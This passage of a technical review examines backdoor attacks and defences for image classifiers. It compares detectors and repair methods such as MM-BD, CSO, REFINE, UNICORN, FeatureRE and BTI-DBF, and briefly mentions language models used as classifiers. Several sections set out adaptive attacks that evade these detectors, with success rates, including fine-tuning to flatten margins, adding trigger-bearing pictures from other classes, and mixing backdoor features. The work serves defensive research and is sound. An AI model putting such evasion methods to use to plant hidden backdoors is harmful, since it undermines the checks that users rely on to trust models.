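where r is the largest margin and H(r) is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below it. The exponent allows for the fact that the largest of several values is naturally high. With ten classes, a margin at the 99th percentile gives a p-value of 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A margin at the 99.9th percentile gives about 0.009, and the method flags the model.

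In theory, this threshold flags 5% of clean models, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 4 of 30. The distribution is fitted to only nine margins there, so its tail is uncertain. In one analysis, a threshold of 0.005 removed the false alarms but lowered the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%.

MM-BD detected all ten WaNet models and eight of ten IAD models when 10% of the training pictures were poisoned. Unlike a search for a reusable patch, MM-BD can choose the picture and the pattern together, so IAD's cross-trigger training does not defeat it. MM-BD takes 27 seconds on a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 308 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

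### When the largest margin is not the target's

MM-BD still assumes that one label will stand out. In an all-to-all backdoor, every class is a target, so there are no ordinary margins for comparison. Wang and colleagues found that all-to-all models had clearly larger margins than clean models, but a defender needs a threshold calibrated beforehand to use that difference. Clean models can also have an abnormal margin, such as when one class has far more training images than the others. When Wang and colleagues trained a clean model to have a large margin for one class, MM-BD's p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹.

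An attacker who knows how MM-BD works and controls training can evade it. In one adaptive attack, the experimenters fine-tuned a backdoored model to lower the target label's maximum margin and raise those of the other labels. The backdoor kept an ASR of 96.04%, but the p-value rose to 0.34, so MM-BD missed it. One round of fine-tuning took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for ordinary training, but an attacker has to run the attack only once.

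Low poisoning rates can make detection harder even without any such effort. If the trigger adds little to the target class's margin, a clean class with distinctive features may have a margin just as large. The class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) penalty of Yang and colleagues addresses this by steering a search away from a class's ordinary features.

Suppose the target label has a margin of 20, with 12 from ordinary features and 8 from the backdoor, and a clean class has a margin of 19. The two are hard to tell apart. If the penalty removed the ordinary contribution completely, the margins would be 8 and 0. In practice the penalty removes only part of that contribution. The defender also needs clean pictures, which plain MM-BD does not require. Ten per class worked well in the experiments, but with one per class, false alarms rose to 30%.

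The next table gives more detection rates from the CIFAR-10 tests of CSO described earlier. In those tests, the attacker poisoned few pictures, from 0.1% for the patch to 5% for WaNet, IAD and the clean-label attack.

| Method | Patch | WaNet | IAD | Clean-label | BppAttack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 54% | 56% | 34% | 74% | 40% | 48% |
| BTI-DBF | 72% | 34% | 32% | 4% | 6% | 100% |
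| MM-BD | 82% | 90% | 76% | 30% | 0% | 14% |
| MM-BD with CSO | 92% | 88% | 84% | 76% | 36% | 4% |

The penalty helps most with the clean-label attack and BppAttack but makes no real difference for WaNet. With 10% of the pictures poisoned, plain MM-BD detected 66% of BppAttack backdoors and the CSO version detected 88%, so the zero in the table is largely due to the low poisoning rate.

These results support the sceptics, because both versions of the margin test raised far fewer false alarms than the two inversion methods. But BTI-DBF's false-alarm rate seems to depend heavily on the decision rule and the models. BTI-DBF always outputs a target label, so Yang and colleagues had to add a rule for calling a model clean. The rule in the table flags a model if the most common label covers more than a tenth of the generated pictures, which would be true of almost any model. With a much stricter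 threshold, false alarms fell only to 60%, and patch detection fell to 12%. In the BAN experiments, however, BTI-DBF flagged none of 20 clean models.

The tests also weaken the original MM-BD paper's claim that the method works regardless of the number of source classes. When the attack used only one source class, plain MM-BD detected 66% of the patch backdoors, 10% of the IAD backdoors and none of the WaNet ones. CSO raised these rates to 96%, 48% and 20%.

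Yang and colleagues then made one-source backdoors harder to detect by also putting the trigger on correctly labelled pictures from other classes. The network learns to ignore the trigger on those classes. With a patch trigger, adding enough of these pictures to make up 0.3% of the training set lowered the CSO version's detection rate from 96% to 46% and the ASR only from 92% to 89%. The attacker did not need any control over training.

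### Repair without a trigger

The MM-BD paper also proposes a repair method, MM-BM, which caps each neuron's activation. It sets the caps as low as possible while keeping the logits on a few clean images nearly unchanged. A trigger that works by producing very large activations then loses its effect. The defender doesn't need to know the target label or change any weights.

With 20 clean pictures per class, MM-BM reduced the ASR of a patch from 99.9% to 1.8%, and benign accuracy fell by one percentage point. Unlearning with the patch that Neural Cleanse inverted left an ASR of 28.3%, although it used 500 pictures per class and was given the correct target label. MM-BM also reduced the ASR to 8.74% for WaNet and 12.30% for IAD. But it failed on a faint chessboard pattern, which still had an ASR of 99.5%, because that trigger produces activations only slightly larger than those of clean pictures.

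Chen and colleagues designed REFINE to work without an inverted trigger, because inversion may recover the wrong one. A simpler option is to alter every incoming picture to try to disrupt any trigger it carries, but this can also damage the ordinary content. On CIFAR-10, shrinking and padding the pictures reduced WaNet's ASR from 99.97% to 34.79%, but also reduced benign accuracy from 91.15% to 84.45%.

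They attribute this trade-off to the fixed meaning of the labels. An altered picture of a cat must still look like a cat to the model, so the alteration can't go very far. REFINE removes this requirement by adapting model reprogramming, a way to make a trained model do a new task without changing its weights. The defender chooses a random shuffle S of the labels in which every label moves, for example from "cat" to "ship". A U-Net T then learns to turn pictures that the model calls "cat" into pictures that it calls "ship", and the defender reads the answer "ship" as "cat". The final label is

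S⁻¹( M(T(x)) ).

The clean pictures need no labels, because training uses the suspect model's predictions as labels. A second term in the loss pulls altered pictures of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, which mainly helps preserve benign accuracy.

Chen and colleagues support the argument with a theorem that limits the average change in the model's output probabilities to 2α√K · W, where W measures how far the alteration moves the features of the pictures as a group. A defence that barely moves the features could therefore barely change the outputs. The factor α is the largest factor by which knowing x raises the probability density of T(x). But a U-Net returns exactly one picture for each input, which makes α infinite, so the theorem sets no limit for alterations of this kind and the case for REFINE has to rest on its experiments.

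The table compares the ASR after BTI-DBF's purification and after REFINE. The ImageNet subset has 50 classes.

| Attack | BTI-DBF, CIFAR-10 | REFINE, CIFAR-10 | BTI-DBF, ImageNet subset | REFINE, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 5.60% | 0.78% | 6.17% | 1.81% |
| Blend | 61.52% | 1.73% | 97.67% | 1.11% |
| WaNet | 4.37% | 0.97% | 92.17% | 1.36% |
| Clean-label | 88.92% | 0.80% | 73.81% | 0% |

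REFINE kept benign accuracy within three percentage points of the original on CIFAR-10. In a separate test of seven attacks, six kept an attack success rate above 60% without the shuffle, and all seven fell below 2% with it.

Part of that fall follows automatically from REFINE's shuffling of the labels. Suppose the target label is "dog", REFINE maps "dog" to "truck", and a trigger on a picture of a cat survives the U-Net. The model outputs "dog", REFINE changes this to "truck", and the attack counts as a failure even though the label is still wrong. BTI-DBF doesn't shuffle the labels, so a surviving trigger counts against it. Chen and colleagues assess the defences by benign accuracy and ASR, neither of which measures how many triggered pictures receive their true labels. The comparison therefore shows that REFINE stops the attacker from choosing the label, but not that it restores the correct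 one.

The shuffle also makes the U-Net do much of the classifying, since it has to recognise a cat before it can turn it into something the model classifies as a ship. This may be why REFINE raised the accuracy of a weak vision transformer from 67% to 76%. It would also explain why REFINE needs so much data. With a fifth of CIFAR-10, about four times as many pictures as BTI-DBF used, benign accuracy fell from 92.31% to 83.93%. The seven attacks did not include IAD, ISSBA or BppAttack, so it is unclear how well REFINE handles these per-image triggers.

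### What a recovered trigger adds

MM-BD reports the target label without a trigger, so inversion isn't the only way to find it. MM-BM shows that some repairs don't need a trigger either. Some inversion methods also make repairs without putting a trigger on any picture, as FeatureRE does with its neuron flip.

But some sceptics accept that recovering the trigger accurately helps with later tasks. Miller and Kesidis, who worked on MM-BD, also co-wrote *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which extends the CSO approach to language models used as classifiers. *CSO-LLM* states that accurate inversion "greatly simplifies" cleaning the training data, repairing the model and catching attackers who try to use the backdoor. MM-BD's high-margin picture is little help with these tasks, because it is a complete picture, with no separate change a defender could look for in other inputs.

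Chen and colleagues also concede that inversion can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and protection, since a defender who knows the trigger can remove it and leave the rest of the picture alone. They object that current methods often recover the wrong trigger, and the blend results support this objection. Inversion may do better on the chessboard pattern, on which MM-BM failed. BTI-DBF's unlearning removed a chessboard backdoor, though the patterns and training differed.

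A trigger is also evidence that other people can check, by putting it on new pictures and counting how many change label. A small p-value shows only that one margin is unusual. MM-BD's test would have wrongly flagged the clean model whose margin was deliberately enlarged. If an auditor searched for a trigger and found none that worked on ordinary pictures, they would have good reason to doubt the alarm. A working trigger would show that the model has a weakness, although clean models can have such weaknesses too.

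A defender can also use the two approaches in sequence. If MM-BD flags a label, the defender can run UNICORN on that label first and may not have to search the others.

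## Whether an inverted trigger that works is the attacker's trigger

If MM-BD flags a label and UNICORN then finds an image change that sends almost every picture to it, the defender has a trigger that works. It may still not be the attacker's trigger. Papers on inversion claim success for four different results:

- The inverted trigger sends clean pictures to the label under test.
- The search points to the attacker's target label and not to some other label.
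- The inverted trigger produces much the same activations as the attacker's.
- The inverted trigger changes the pixels in much the same way as the attacker's.

A defender can check only whether an inverted trigger works, because the other checks require knowledge of the attack. In published results, triggers that pass one check often fail another.

### Triggers that work through different activations

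In the UNICORN paper, Wang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the activations from inverted triggers and those from the attacker's triggers. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of activations that differ only in scale and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB0, one of the nine network designs they used. For the last column, they loosened the disentanglement limit until it excluded almost nothing.

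| Attack | ASR of the inverted trigger | Similarity | Similarity, limit loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.95% | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 1977 filter | 92.42% | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| WaNet | 85.93% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| BppAttack | 95.89% | 0.69 | 0.43 |

The inverted trigger for BppAttack has a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the one for WaNet, but it produces activations less similar to those of the attacker's trigger. A high ASR therefore doesn't reliably indicate that an inverted trigger is close to the attacker's in feature space.

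It is hard to judge whether 0.69 is a good match, because the paper doesn't give the similarity between a triggered picture and the same picture left unchanged. That similarity can be well above zero, as in the small example network from earlier. Three classes have the scores a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the target class has the score a₅ + 2a₄, where a₄ carries the backdoor and a₅ carries ordinary evidence for the target class. A clean picture has the activations (3, 0, 0, 0.2, 0), and the attacker's trigger raises a₄ to 5. The clean and triggered activations have a similarity of 0.57 before any inverted trigger is applied. An inverted trigger that raises a₄ to 4 has a similarity of 0.99 to the attacker's. One that raises a₅ to 5 instead has a similarity of only 0.29, yet it also works, since the target's score of 5.4 is higher than the next highest score, 3.

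The last column of the table can roughly substitute for the missing baseline. It shows that a search with almost no limits on which weakness it uses scores 0.43 to 0.56. The full method gets about halfway from there to a perfect match for the filter, WaNet and BppAttack, and further for the patch.

Using more data or tuning one setting at a time would probably not bring the inverted trigger much closer to the attacker's. Using 50 clean images per class instead of 10 changed the similarity by no more than 0.01 for any of the four attacks. Wang and colleagues also varied five settings for each attack, and the default always gave a similarity within 0.01 of the best. They don't say how they chose the defaults, but if they used this similarity, they relied on the attacker's trigger, which a defender does not have.

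### Why few searches aim to match the pixels

An inverted trigger can work without looking like the attacker's. Neural Cleanse found some in a different part of the image from the original, and Qiao and colleagues describe a range of working patches for a backdoor trained with only one. A search that maximises ASR favours any patch that scores higher than the attacker's. The network's weights may not contain enough information to identify the patch the attacker used.

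Xu and colleagues cite Qiao and colleagues' work as their reason for measuring distance in feature space instead of pixels. This choice is sensible for repair, where the defender needs to activate the same backdoor, but it would not help an investigator recognise the attacker's trigger on a photograph or a road sign.

### Searches that point to the wrong label

Xu and colleagues tested the older methods the same way as BTI-DBF, running five searches on each of ten models per attack. The table shows the target-label hit rate, in percent, on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, in that order.

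| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 / 100 / 96 | 82 / 100 / 92 | 100 / 100 / 92 | 100 / 94 / 98 |
| Blend | 100 / 98 / 100 | 92 / 92 / 88 | 96 / 92 / 96 | 100 / 96 / 100 |
| WaNet | 16 / 36 / 20 | 18 / 32 / 34 | 86 / 34 / 28 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| IAD | 18 / 22 / 18 | 22 / 24 / 22 | 18 / 32 / 32 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| BppAttack | 16 / 18 / 4 | 16 / 12 / 18 | 34 / 18 / 42 | 98 / 100 / 94 |

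For patches and blends, every method usually finds the right label. For the other three attacks, BTI-DBF almost always finds it, while no other method reaches 50% except UNICORN against WaNet on CIFAR-10.

The failures on the larger datasets are less complete than they look. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, but only 2.3% among the 43 road signs and 1% on the ImageNet subset. A hit rate of 34% there means the search often finds some trace of the backdoor, although not often enough to rely on. The rates are also less precise than 50 trials would suggest, because repeated searches on one model may tend to give the same answer. If so, a rate of 20% may only mean that the method succeeded on two of the ten models.

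### Why FeatureRE scores 93% in one paper and 18% in another

In the FeatureRE paper, Wang and colleagues report detection accuracies of 93% for WaNet and 95% for IAD on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues report hit rates of 18% and 22% for FeatureRE on the same attacks and dataset. Neither paper explains the difference, so what follows is inference.

The two numbers measure different things, because FeatureRE's accuracy counts a backdoored model as detected even if the method flags the wrong label. But this difference can't explain much of the gap. FeatureRE flagged only one of 20 clean models. If the nine non-target labels in a backdoored model cause false alarms about as rarely, FeatureRE flagged the wrong label in about one of its 18 WaNet detections and the right label in the rest.

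More importantly, the two tests put different things through the model. FeatureRE's test pastes the inverted pattern into a clean picture's activations, and its search never requires the model to give the generated pictures the target label. Xu and colleagues classified the generated pictures themselves. FeatureRE could therefore have found the right neurons and still failed their test.

Their own repair results support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE's neuron flip reduced the attacker's ASR from 99.59% to 0.02% for WaNet and from 99.41% to 0.39% for IAD, and benign accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The flip would be unlikely to do this if the mask had missed the backdoor neurons. For BppAttack, however, the hit rate was 16% and the ASR after repair was still 100%, so the search itself had probably failed. The argument would be weaker if Xu and colleagues gave FeatureRE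 the target label for the repair, and they do not say whether they did.

The models also differed. Xu and colleagues' WaNet network had a benign accuracy of 94.53%, compared with an average of 91.84% in the FeatureRE paper, so the two groups trained their networks differently. FeatureRE's fixed limit on the spread of activations may suit one group's networks and not the other's. Xu and colleagues ran the competing methods with the default settings from the original papers, but for their own method they used an image limit within the range that worked best. With its default settings, FeatureRE still found the right label in 82% of trials for patches and 92% for blends, but the defaults may have suited WaNet and IAD badly.

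BTI-DBF's perfect scores may depend just as much on the models and settings. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it named the right target label for only 34% of WaNet and 32% of IAD backdoors. Their decision rule flagged every clean model and presumably every backdoored one too, so these figures measure only how often BTI-DBF picked the right label. Both FeatureRE and BTI-DBF have done much better in their inventors' tests than in other people's.

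The difference in what the tests feed the model seems to best explain FeatureRE's results on WaNet and IAD, because it also accounts for the successful repairs.

### When the search already has the right label

UNICORN's results need a different explanation, because its search does require the generated images to be classified as the label under test. Its 86% hit rate for WaNet on CIFAR-10 is consistent with Wang and colleagues' own tests, in which it detected 18 of 20 models. They did not test it on IAD, so its 18% hit rate there does not conflict with their results. The results for BppAttack on CIFAR-10 are harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 99.33% for the inverted triggers on ResNet18, but Xu and colleagues found the right label in only 34% of trials. For WaNet on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 99.74% and Xu and colleagues a hit rate of 28%, although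 the two groups used different subsets of the dataset.

Both results can be correct if the ASR comes from the search for the true target label. The ASR would then show that searching for the right label finds a working trigger, but not how often searching for other labels finds one that works even better.

Even if each wrong label has only a small chance of producing a better trigger than the true label, those chances add up when there are many labels. Suppose the chance is 1.7% for every wrong label. With nine wrong labels, the true label produces the best trigger 86% of the time, which matches UNICORN's hit rate for WaNet on CIFAR-10. With the 42 wrong labels of GTSRB, the predicted rate is 49% and the observed rate is 34%. With the 99 wrong labels of the ImageNet subset, the predicted rate is 18% and the observed rate is 28%. The match is rough, and the chances are unlikely to be equal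 or independent. But the calculation shows that a search can rarely rank any particular wrong label above the true one and still usually choose a wrong label when there are 100 to choose from.

Patches are an exception to this pattern, since UNICORN still found the right label in 92% of the ImageNet trials with patch triggers. A likely reason is that the true trigger is easier to find when it is a patch, so triggers inverted for other labels rarely beat it.

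### Small feature distances that mean little

Xu and colleagues also measured feature distance. These are their CIFAR-10 results, where a lower number means the generated pictures are closer to the attacker's.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.20 | 22.52 | 18.34 | 7.81 |
| Blend | 6.49 | 33.10 | 2.19 | 1.79 |
| Clean-label | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
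| WaNet | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| IAD | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| BppAttack | 11.75 | 11.79 | 12.38 | 6.38 |

IAD's trigger is not necessarily the easiest to recover, even though every method has a small distance for it. Neural Cleanse has a distance of 0.09 for both IAD and the clean-label attack, but its hit rate is 18% for IAD and 100% for the clean-label attack. BTI-DBF has a hit rate of 98% for BppAttack despite a distance of 6.38.

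Distances are hard to compare across attacks because each attack has its own networks, activations have no fixed scale, and triggers differ in how far they move the activations. If IAD's trigger moves them by an average of 0.1, then a method that returns every picture unchanged has a distance of 0.1. The paper does not give the distance for unchanged pictures, so readers can't tell from the table whether 0.09 is a close match or almost no match. Xu and colleagues also plotted the activations with t-SNE, which places similar pictures near each other. For IAD, the pictures from FeatureRE and UNICORN lay well apart from those with the real trigger, which suggests that the match is poor.

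Comparing methods within one row avoids most of these problems, but distance and hit rate can still disagree:

- For BppAttack on GTSRB, the patch search with a topological prior had a distance of 1.06 and a hit rate of 24%. BTI-DBF had a distance of 1.64 and a hit rate of 100%.
- For IAD on ImageNet, UNICORN was slightly closer than BTI-DBF, at 0.27 compared with 0.29, but its hit rate was 32% compared with 100%.
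- For patches on GTSRB, FeatureRE had a distance of 304.06 and always found the right label. BTI-DBF had a distance of 8.03 and missed it in 6% of trials.

Xu and colleagues noticed that some methods with small feature distances fail to produce the target label, and left the explanation to future work. One possible reason is that feature distance weights every activation equally, while the backdoor may depend on only a few. In the example network, the attacker's trigger produces the activations (3, 0, 0, 5, 0). A search that reaches (3, 0, 0, 1.4, 0) is 3.6 away and fails, because the target scores only 2.8. A search that reaches (0, 3, 3, 5, 0) is 5.2 away but succeeds, because it exactly matches the fourth activation, the only one that matters here.

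### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Defenders who want to repair a model may not care whether they have the attacker's trigger, as long as removing the one they found also removes the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that removing even the attacker's exact trigger is not enough to remove the backdoor, because poisoned training creates a region in feature space that many different image changes can reach, of which the attacker's trigger is only one.

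To find others, they start from the attacker's trigger. They average the activations of clean pictures and of triggered ones, subtract the clean average from the triggered one, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction d. In a network with a patch backdoor, they moved the activations of 100 clean pictures along d without changing any pixels. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the trigger itself moves the activations, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

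Their attack then changes each picture x separately. It looks for a picture x' that maximises

−L(M(x'), yₜ) + β·(A(x')·d),

where no pixel may change by more than a set amount. A here ends at the network's last pooling layer, which has 512 activations. The first term pushes the picture towards the target label yₜ, and the second, with weight β, pushes its activations along d. An ordinary targeted adversarial attack uses only the first term.

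The table gives attack success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the first three rows, the two pixel-level searches could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255. NAD is a repair method that fine-tunes a model to imitate the inner activations of a clean one.

| Measurement | Patch | Blend | WaNet | IAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's trigger | 97.30% | 83.98% | 60.29% | 88.32% |
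| Guided attack | 99.78% | 99.53% | 100% | 92.36% |
| Ordinary targeted attack | 99.89% | 99.67% | 100% | 93.63% |
| Attacker's trigger after BAN's repair | 11.73% | 9.44% | 8.58% | 21.13% |
| Guided attack after BAN's repair | 80.88% | 87.48% | 81.96% | 74.22% |
| Attacker's trigger after NAD | 8.92% | 7.86% | 10.37% | 10.43% |
| Guided attack after NAD | 63.38% | 79.11% | 68.06% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correctly labelled pictures carrying the attacker's own trigger, as a defender could after a perfect inversion. The trigger's success rate fell to about chance, except for IAD, but the guided attack often still worked. Fine-tuning on the alternative triggers was even less effective. On CIFAR-10, a new guided attack limited to 8 brightness levels then succeeded on 97.24% of pictures for the patch, 95.13% for the blend and 99.04% for WaNet, but only 10.39%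 for IAD.

### Whether the alternative triggers use the backdoor

According to the abstract, the paper proves that alternative triggers exist and are an inevitable result of backdoor training, but the body gives assumptions and a geometric argument, not a theorem. One assumption is that a trigger usually still works after a small random change to the picture, which already assumes that similar triggers exist. The argument for very different triggers is that a network maps many pictures to similar activations, so there should be several ways to produce the same shift in activations. This is plausible, but it applies equally to a network without a backdoor.

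The paper's definition of an alternative trigger has the same weakness, because it requires only that the image change differs from the attacker's and that the network usually returns the target label. The aeroplane photograph from earlier would meet the definition, even in a clean model.

The experiments don't remove this doubt. Ordinary targeted attacks usually succeed against standard image classifiers, so backdoored networks have to be compared with clean ones. Abad and colleagues trained clean networks and checked that the attackers' triggers do not work on them, but they do not report running either pixel-level search on those networks. With ResNet-18, when both attacks could change pixels by up to 32 levels, the ordinary attack did at least as well as the guided one in all 12 combinations of dataset and backdoor, so the guidance wasn't necessary for success. For WaNet, both attacks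 succeeded on every picture, although the attacker's own trigger worked on only 60%.

Abad and colleagues reply that the guided attack is tied to the backdoor because it moves the activations further along d. But that movement is partly a result of the search, which rewards it. They also found that d strongly raises the target label's score in the final layer, so any change that raises that score is likely to move the activations somewhat along d, whether or not it uses the backdoor.

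The results still matter for a defender who removes a recovered trigger, because a low success rate afterwards shows only that this trigger has stopped working. Others in the region may still work. Qiao and colleagues had already shown that unlearning one inverted patch can leave the attacker's patch working. Abad and colleagues' tests suggest that the reverse may also happen.

The alternative triggers may be less useful to the attacker than the original, because each picture needs a new search with access to the model, whereas anyone can stick a patch on a road sign. Finding a single alternative trigger that works on many pictures would be much stronger evidence that the backdoor had survived, but Abad and colleagues leave that search to future work.

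They also conclude that detection should be easier than people assumed, because a defender only needs to find any trigger that reaches the region. This doesn't follow without the comparison with clean models, because if a search also finds working triggers in clean models, finding one is no evidence of a backdoor.

### A measurement that could settle the dispute

A better test would compare the shifts that two triggers cause instead of the activations they end with. For an inverted trigger G and the attacker's trigger F, an experimenter can calculate the cosine similarity between

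A(G(x)) − A(x)  and  A(F(x)) − A(x)

and average it over pictures that the search has not used. Subtracting A(x) removes the content that both pictures share, which inflates UNICORN's similarity scores. Multiplying all the activations by 100 makes no difference, so the scale problem with feature distance mostly disappears. In the example network, an inverted trigger that raises a₄ scores 1, however far it raises it, and one that raises only a₅ scores 0.

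Results from real networks would be less clear, because ordinary features of the target class can also move the activations partly in the attacker's direction. The experimenter would therefore have to compute the same score for ordinary adversarial perturbations towards the target label in the same model. An inverted trigger that scored well above these perturbations would be working through the attacker's mechanism, even if its pixels differed greatly from those of the attacker's trigger.

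After each method's developers have tuned it on other models, an experimenter should run all the methods on the same models without telling them the target label. The experimenter could then measure the shift for both the label each method chose and the true label. If UNICORN's triggers for the true label closely matched the attacker's shift but the method often chose another label, its trigger search would be sound, and a defender could use a separate detector such as MM-BD to choose the label. If the triggers matched the attacker's shift no better than ordinary adversarial perturbations do, their high ASR would come from some other weakness in the network, and Xu and colleagues' criticism of the earlier methods would be right.

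## Whether backdoor features stay separable when the attacker adapts

Even if an inverted trigger matches the attacker's shift in every test model, a later attacker may be able to train a backdoor that the search can't recover. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF assume that a defender can separate a trigger's effect in feature space from the ordinary evidence about the class. An attacker who knows this can try to train a backdoor without that separation. This might work if existing backdoors are separable only because nobody trained them not to be, but not if every backdoor needs the separation to function.

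*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting poisoned images is an ill-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack, so every defence relies on some, whether or not its designers state them. The paper describes separability in feature space as one such assumption, which works against many attacks but fails when an attacker deliberately violates it.

### Three kinds of separation

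Researchers use words such as "orthogonal", "decoupled" and "separable" for at least three different properties:

- Independence means that the trigger's features produce the target label whatever else the picture contains. FeatureRE relies on this.
- Distinct activations means that the backdoor uses activations that the network doesn't need for clean pictures. BTI-DBF relies on this.
- Separate clusters means that triggered pictures lie apart from clean pictures of the target class in feature space. Many methods for cleaning training data rely on this.

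A backdoor can lack some of these properties and still work. In the example network from earlier, the target class scores a₅ + 2a₄, where a₄ carries the backdoor and a₅ the ordinary evidence for the class. A clean picture of the first class has activations (3, 0, 0, 0.2, 0), and one of the target class has (0, 0, 0, 0.2, 3). A trigger that raises a₄ to 5 has all three properties. A trigger that raises a₅ to 5 also works on every picture, but the network needs a₅ to classify clean pictures of the target class, so BTI-DBF would treat a₅ as benign and try to leave it unchanged.

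Now suppose that the earlier layers detect the trigger and output exactly (0, 0, 0, 0.2, 3). At this layer, a triggered picture has the same activations as an ordinary picture of the target class, so there is no separate backdoor feature to find. In both of these cases, the trigger always works and clean pictures keep their labels. Training may never produce such networks, but they show that a backdoor can work without being separable at a given layer. A working backdoor guarantees only that a picture and its triggered version have different activations at every layer, because the network gives them different labels.

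### The argument that mixing must cost something

In the FeatureRE paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a successful backdoor must be separate from benign features by the last convolutional layer, because features that separate in one layer stay separate in later ones, and a network that never separates them loses benign accuracy or attack success rate (ASR). They don't explain why mixing the features would reduce accuracy or ASR, but presumably clean images would partly activate the backdoor, or their content would partly suppress it.

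The claim that separation persists is doubtful. In the last version of the example network, triggered pictures are separable from clean pictures of the target class in earlier layers, but a later layer removes the difference. Something similar may happen in real networks, since Ahlers and colleagues suggest that the content of a picture is lost in late layers. Layers also differed in the adaptive test of CEPA, where disturbing a late layer left a strong signal in an early one. Examining only the last convolutional layer is therefore riskier than Wang and colleagues' argument implies.

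The argument for independence is better. If a backdoor sends every picture to the target label, the label can't depend on what else the picture contains. This is true by definition, but it concerns the network's output. It doesn't establish that a small, fixed group of neurons in the last convolutional layer carries the effect, which is what FeatureRE looks for.

### The price in FeatureRE's own test

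Wang and colleagues tested their argument with an attacker who controls training and discourages the network from keeping the two kinds of features orthogonal. They used a patch trigger and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Benign accuracy fell from 94.34% to 87.36%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.98% to 93.67%. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where 50% is chance. The paper doesn't report how many backdoored models it missed. If the test used 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, with one false alarm as in the main experiments, FeatureRE detected seven of the 20 backdoors.

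Wang and colleagues take the losses as confirmation that mixing makes an attack less effective, but they show this for only one attack, and a different one might not be weakened. The extra term in the training loss seems designed to make the output depend on the clean image even when the trigger's features are present. That works directly against the attacker's goal, so some loss of ASR was to be expected. They also report only one version of the attack, whereas a real attacker could try many and keep the best. The best version might lose less than seven percentage points, and FeatureRE could do worse than 65% against it.

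The adapted model misclassifies 12.64% of clean pictures, up from 5.66%. Whether this increase would deter an attacker depends on what the victim can compare the model with. Someone who orders a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 would notice, because many published networks of this kind reach about 94% accuracy. But most customers want a classifier for their own pictures and have no published result to compare it with. In Gu and colleagues' account, customers accept the model if it reaches an agreed accuracy. The adapted model's accuracy is 87.36%, so it would pass if the agreed level were 85%.

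The lower ASR is less of a problem for the attacker, since a trigger that fails about once in 16 attempts is still useful. Ordinary attacks can also reduce accuracy this much. In the BAN paper, Xu, Liu and colleagues made no attempt to evade a defence, and benign accuracy still fell from 93.37% to 86.09% when they raised the share of poisoned images from 5% to 30%. I think the accuracy loss in FeatureRE's test would deter an attacker who has to match a well-known benchmark, but not many others.

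An attacker may also be able to evade a defence by using more computing time instead of giving up accuracy, as the adaptive attack on MM-BD mostly did. That attack shows that a defence can fail without a large drop in the ASR, but it targeted a different assumption, so it doesn't show that features are easy to mix.

### Overlapping activations at almost no cost

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that BTI-DBF also relies on separation to some extent, and they tested it against two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. The first, which they call Adaptive BadNets, targets the assumption of distinct activations by training the network so that the activations BTI-DBF would flag as suspect can also classify clean pictures correctly. The second, an existing attack called Adap-Blended, makes triggered pictures harder to tell from clean ones in feature space. The table compares the results with those for an ordinary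 patch.

| Attack | Benign accuracy | ASR | ASR after purification | ASR after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 92.82% | 99.88% | 1.23% | 1.36% |
| Adaptive BadNets | 92.52% | 99.98% | 5.32% | 0.78% |
| Adap-Blended | 94.68% | 81.46% | 4.84% | 1.85% |

Both defences remained effective, with an ASR of at most 5.32% afterwards and a drop in benign accuracy of at most 4.2 percentage points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the features are very hard to obscure, and that repeating the search five times also helped.

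Adaptive BadNets lowered benign accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points and didn't lower ASR. If it succeeded in mixing the features, then mixing can leave both almost unchanged, contrary to Wang and colleagues' argument. If it didn't, the test is little evidence of how BTI-DBF would handle mixed features. Xu and colleagues don't report how well the suspect activations classified clean pictures after the attack, so it isn't clear which happened. The attack mixes features relative to a mask calculated beforehand, and BTI-DBF may have found a different mask in the finished model.

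The BAN experiments suggest why the attacker sacrificed so little by adapting. With the repaired mask, the suspect activations of an ordinary patch model already classified clean pictures almost as well as the benign ones did. A network seems to have many spare activations that carry class evidence, so it is fairly easy to make some of them classify clean pictures too. In FeatureRE's adaptive attack, the backdoor had to work on every picture while the output still depended on the picture, which is much harder.

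These results show that BTI-DBF can repair the adapted models, but not that it recovered their triggers. Neither the main results nor the appendix gives a target-label hit rate or feature distance for the adaptive attacks. A repair can succeed without recovering the trigger. In the BAN paper's tests, fine-tuning on clean images alone reduced WaNet's ASR from 99.37% to 1.10%, although a patch attack's ASR was still 87.81%. Xu and colleagues would need to report the results of plain fine-tuning on their adapted models to show how much the inverted trigger contributed. A low ASR also does not prove that a model is clean. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that weaknesses may remain after a repair.

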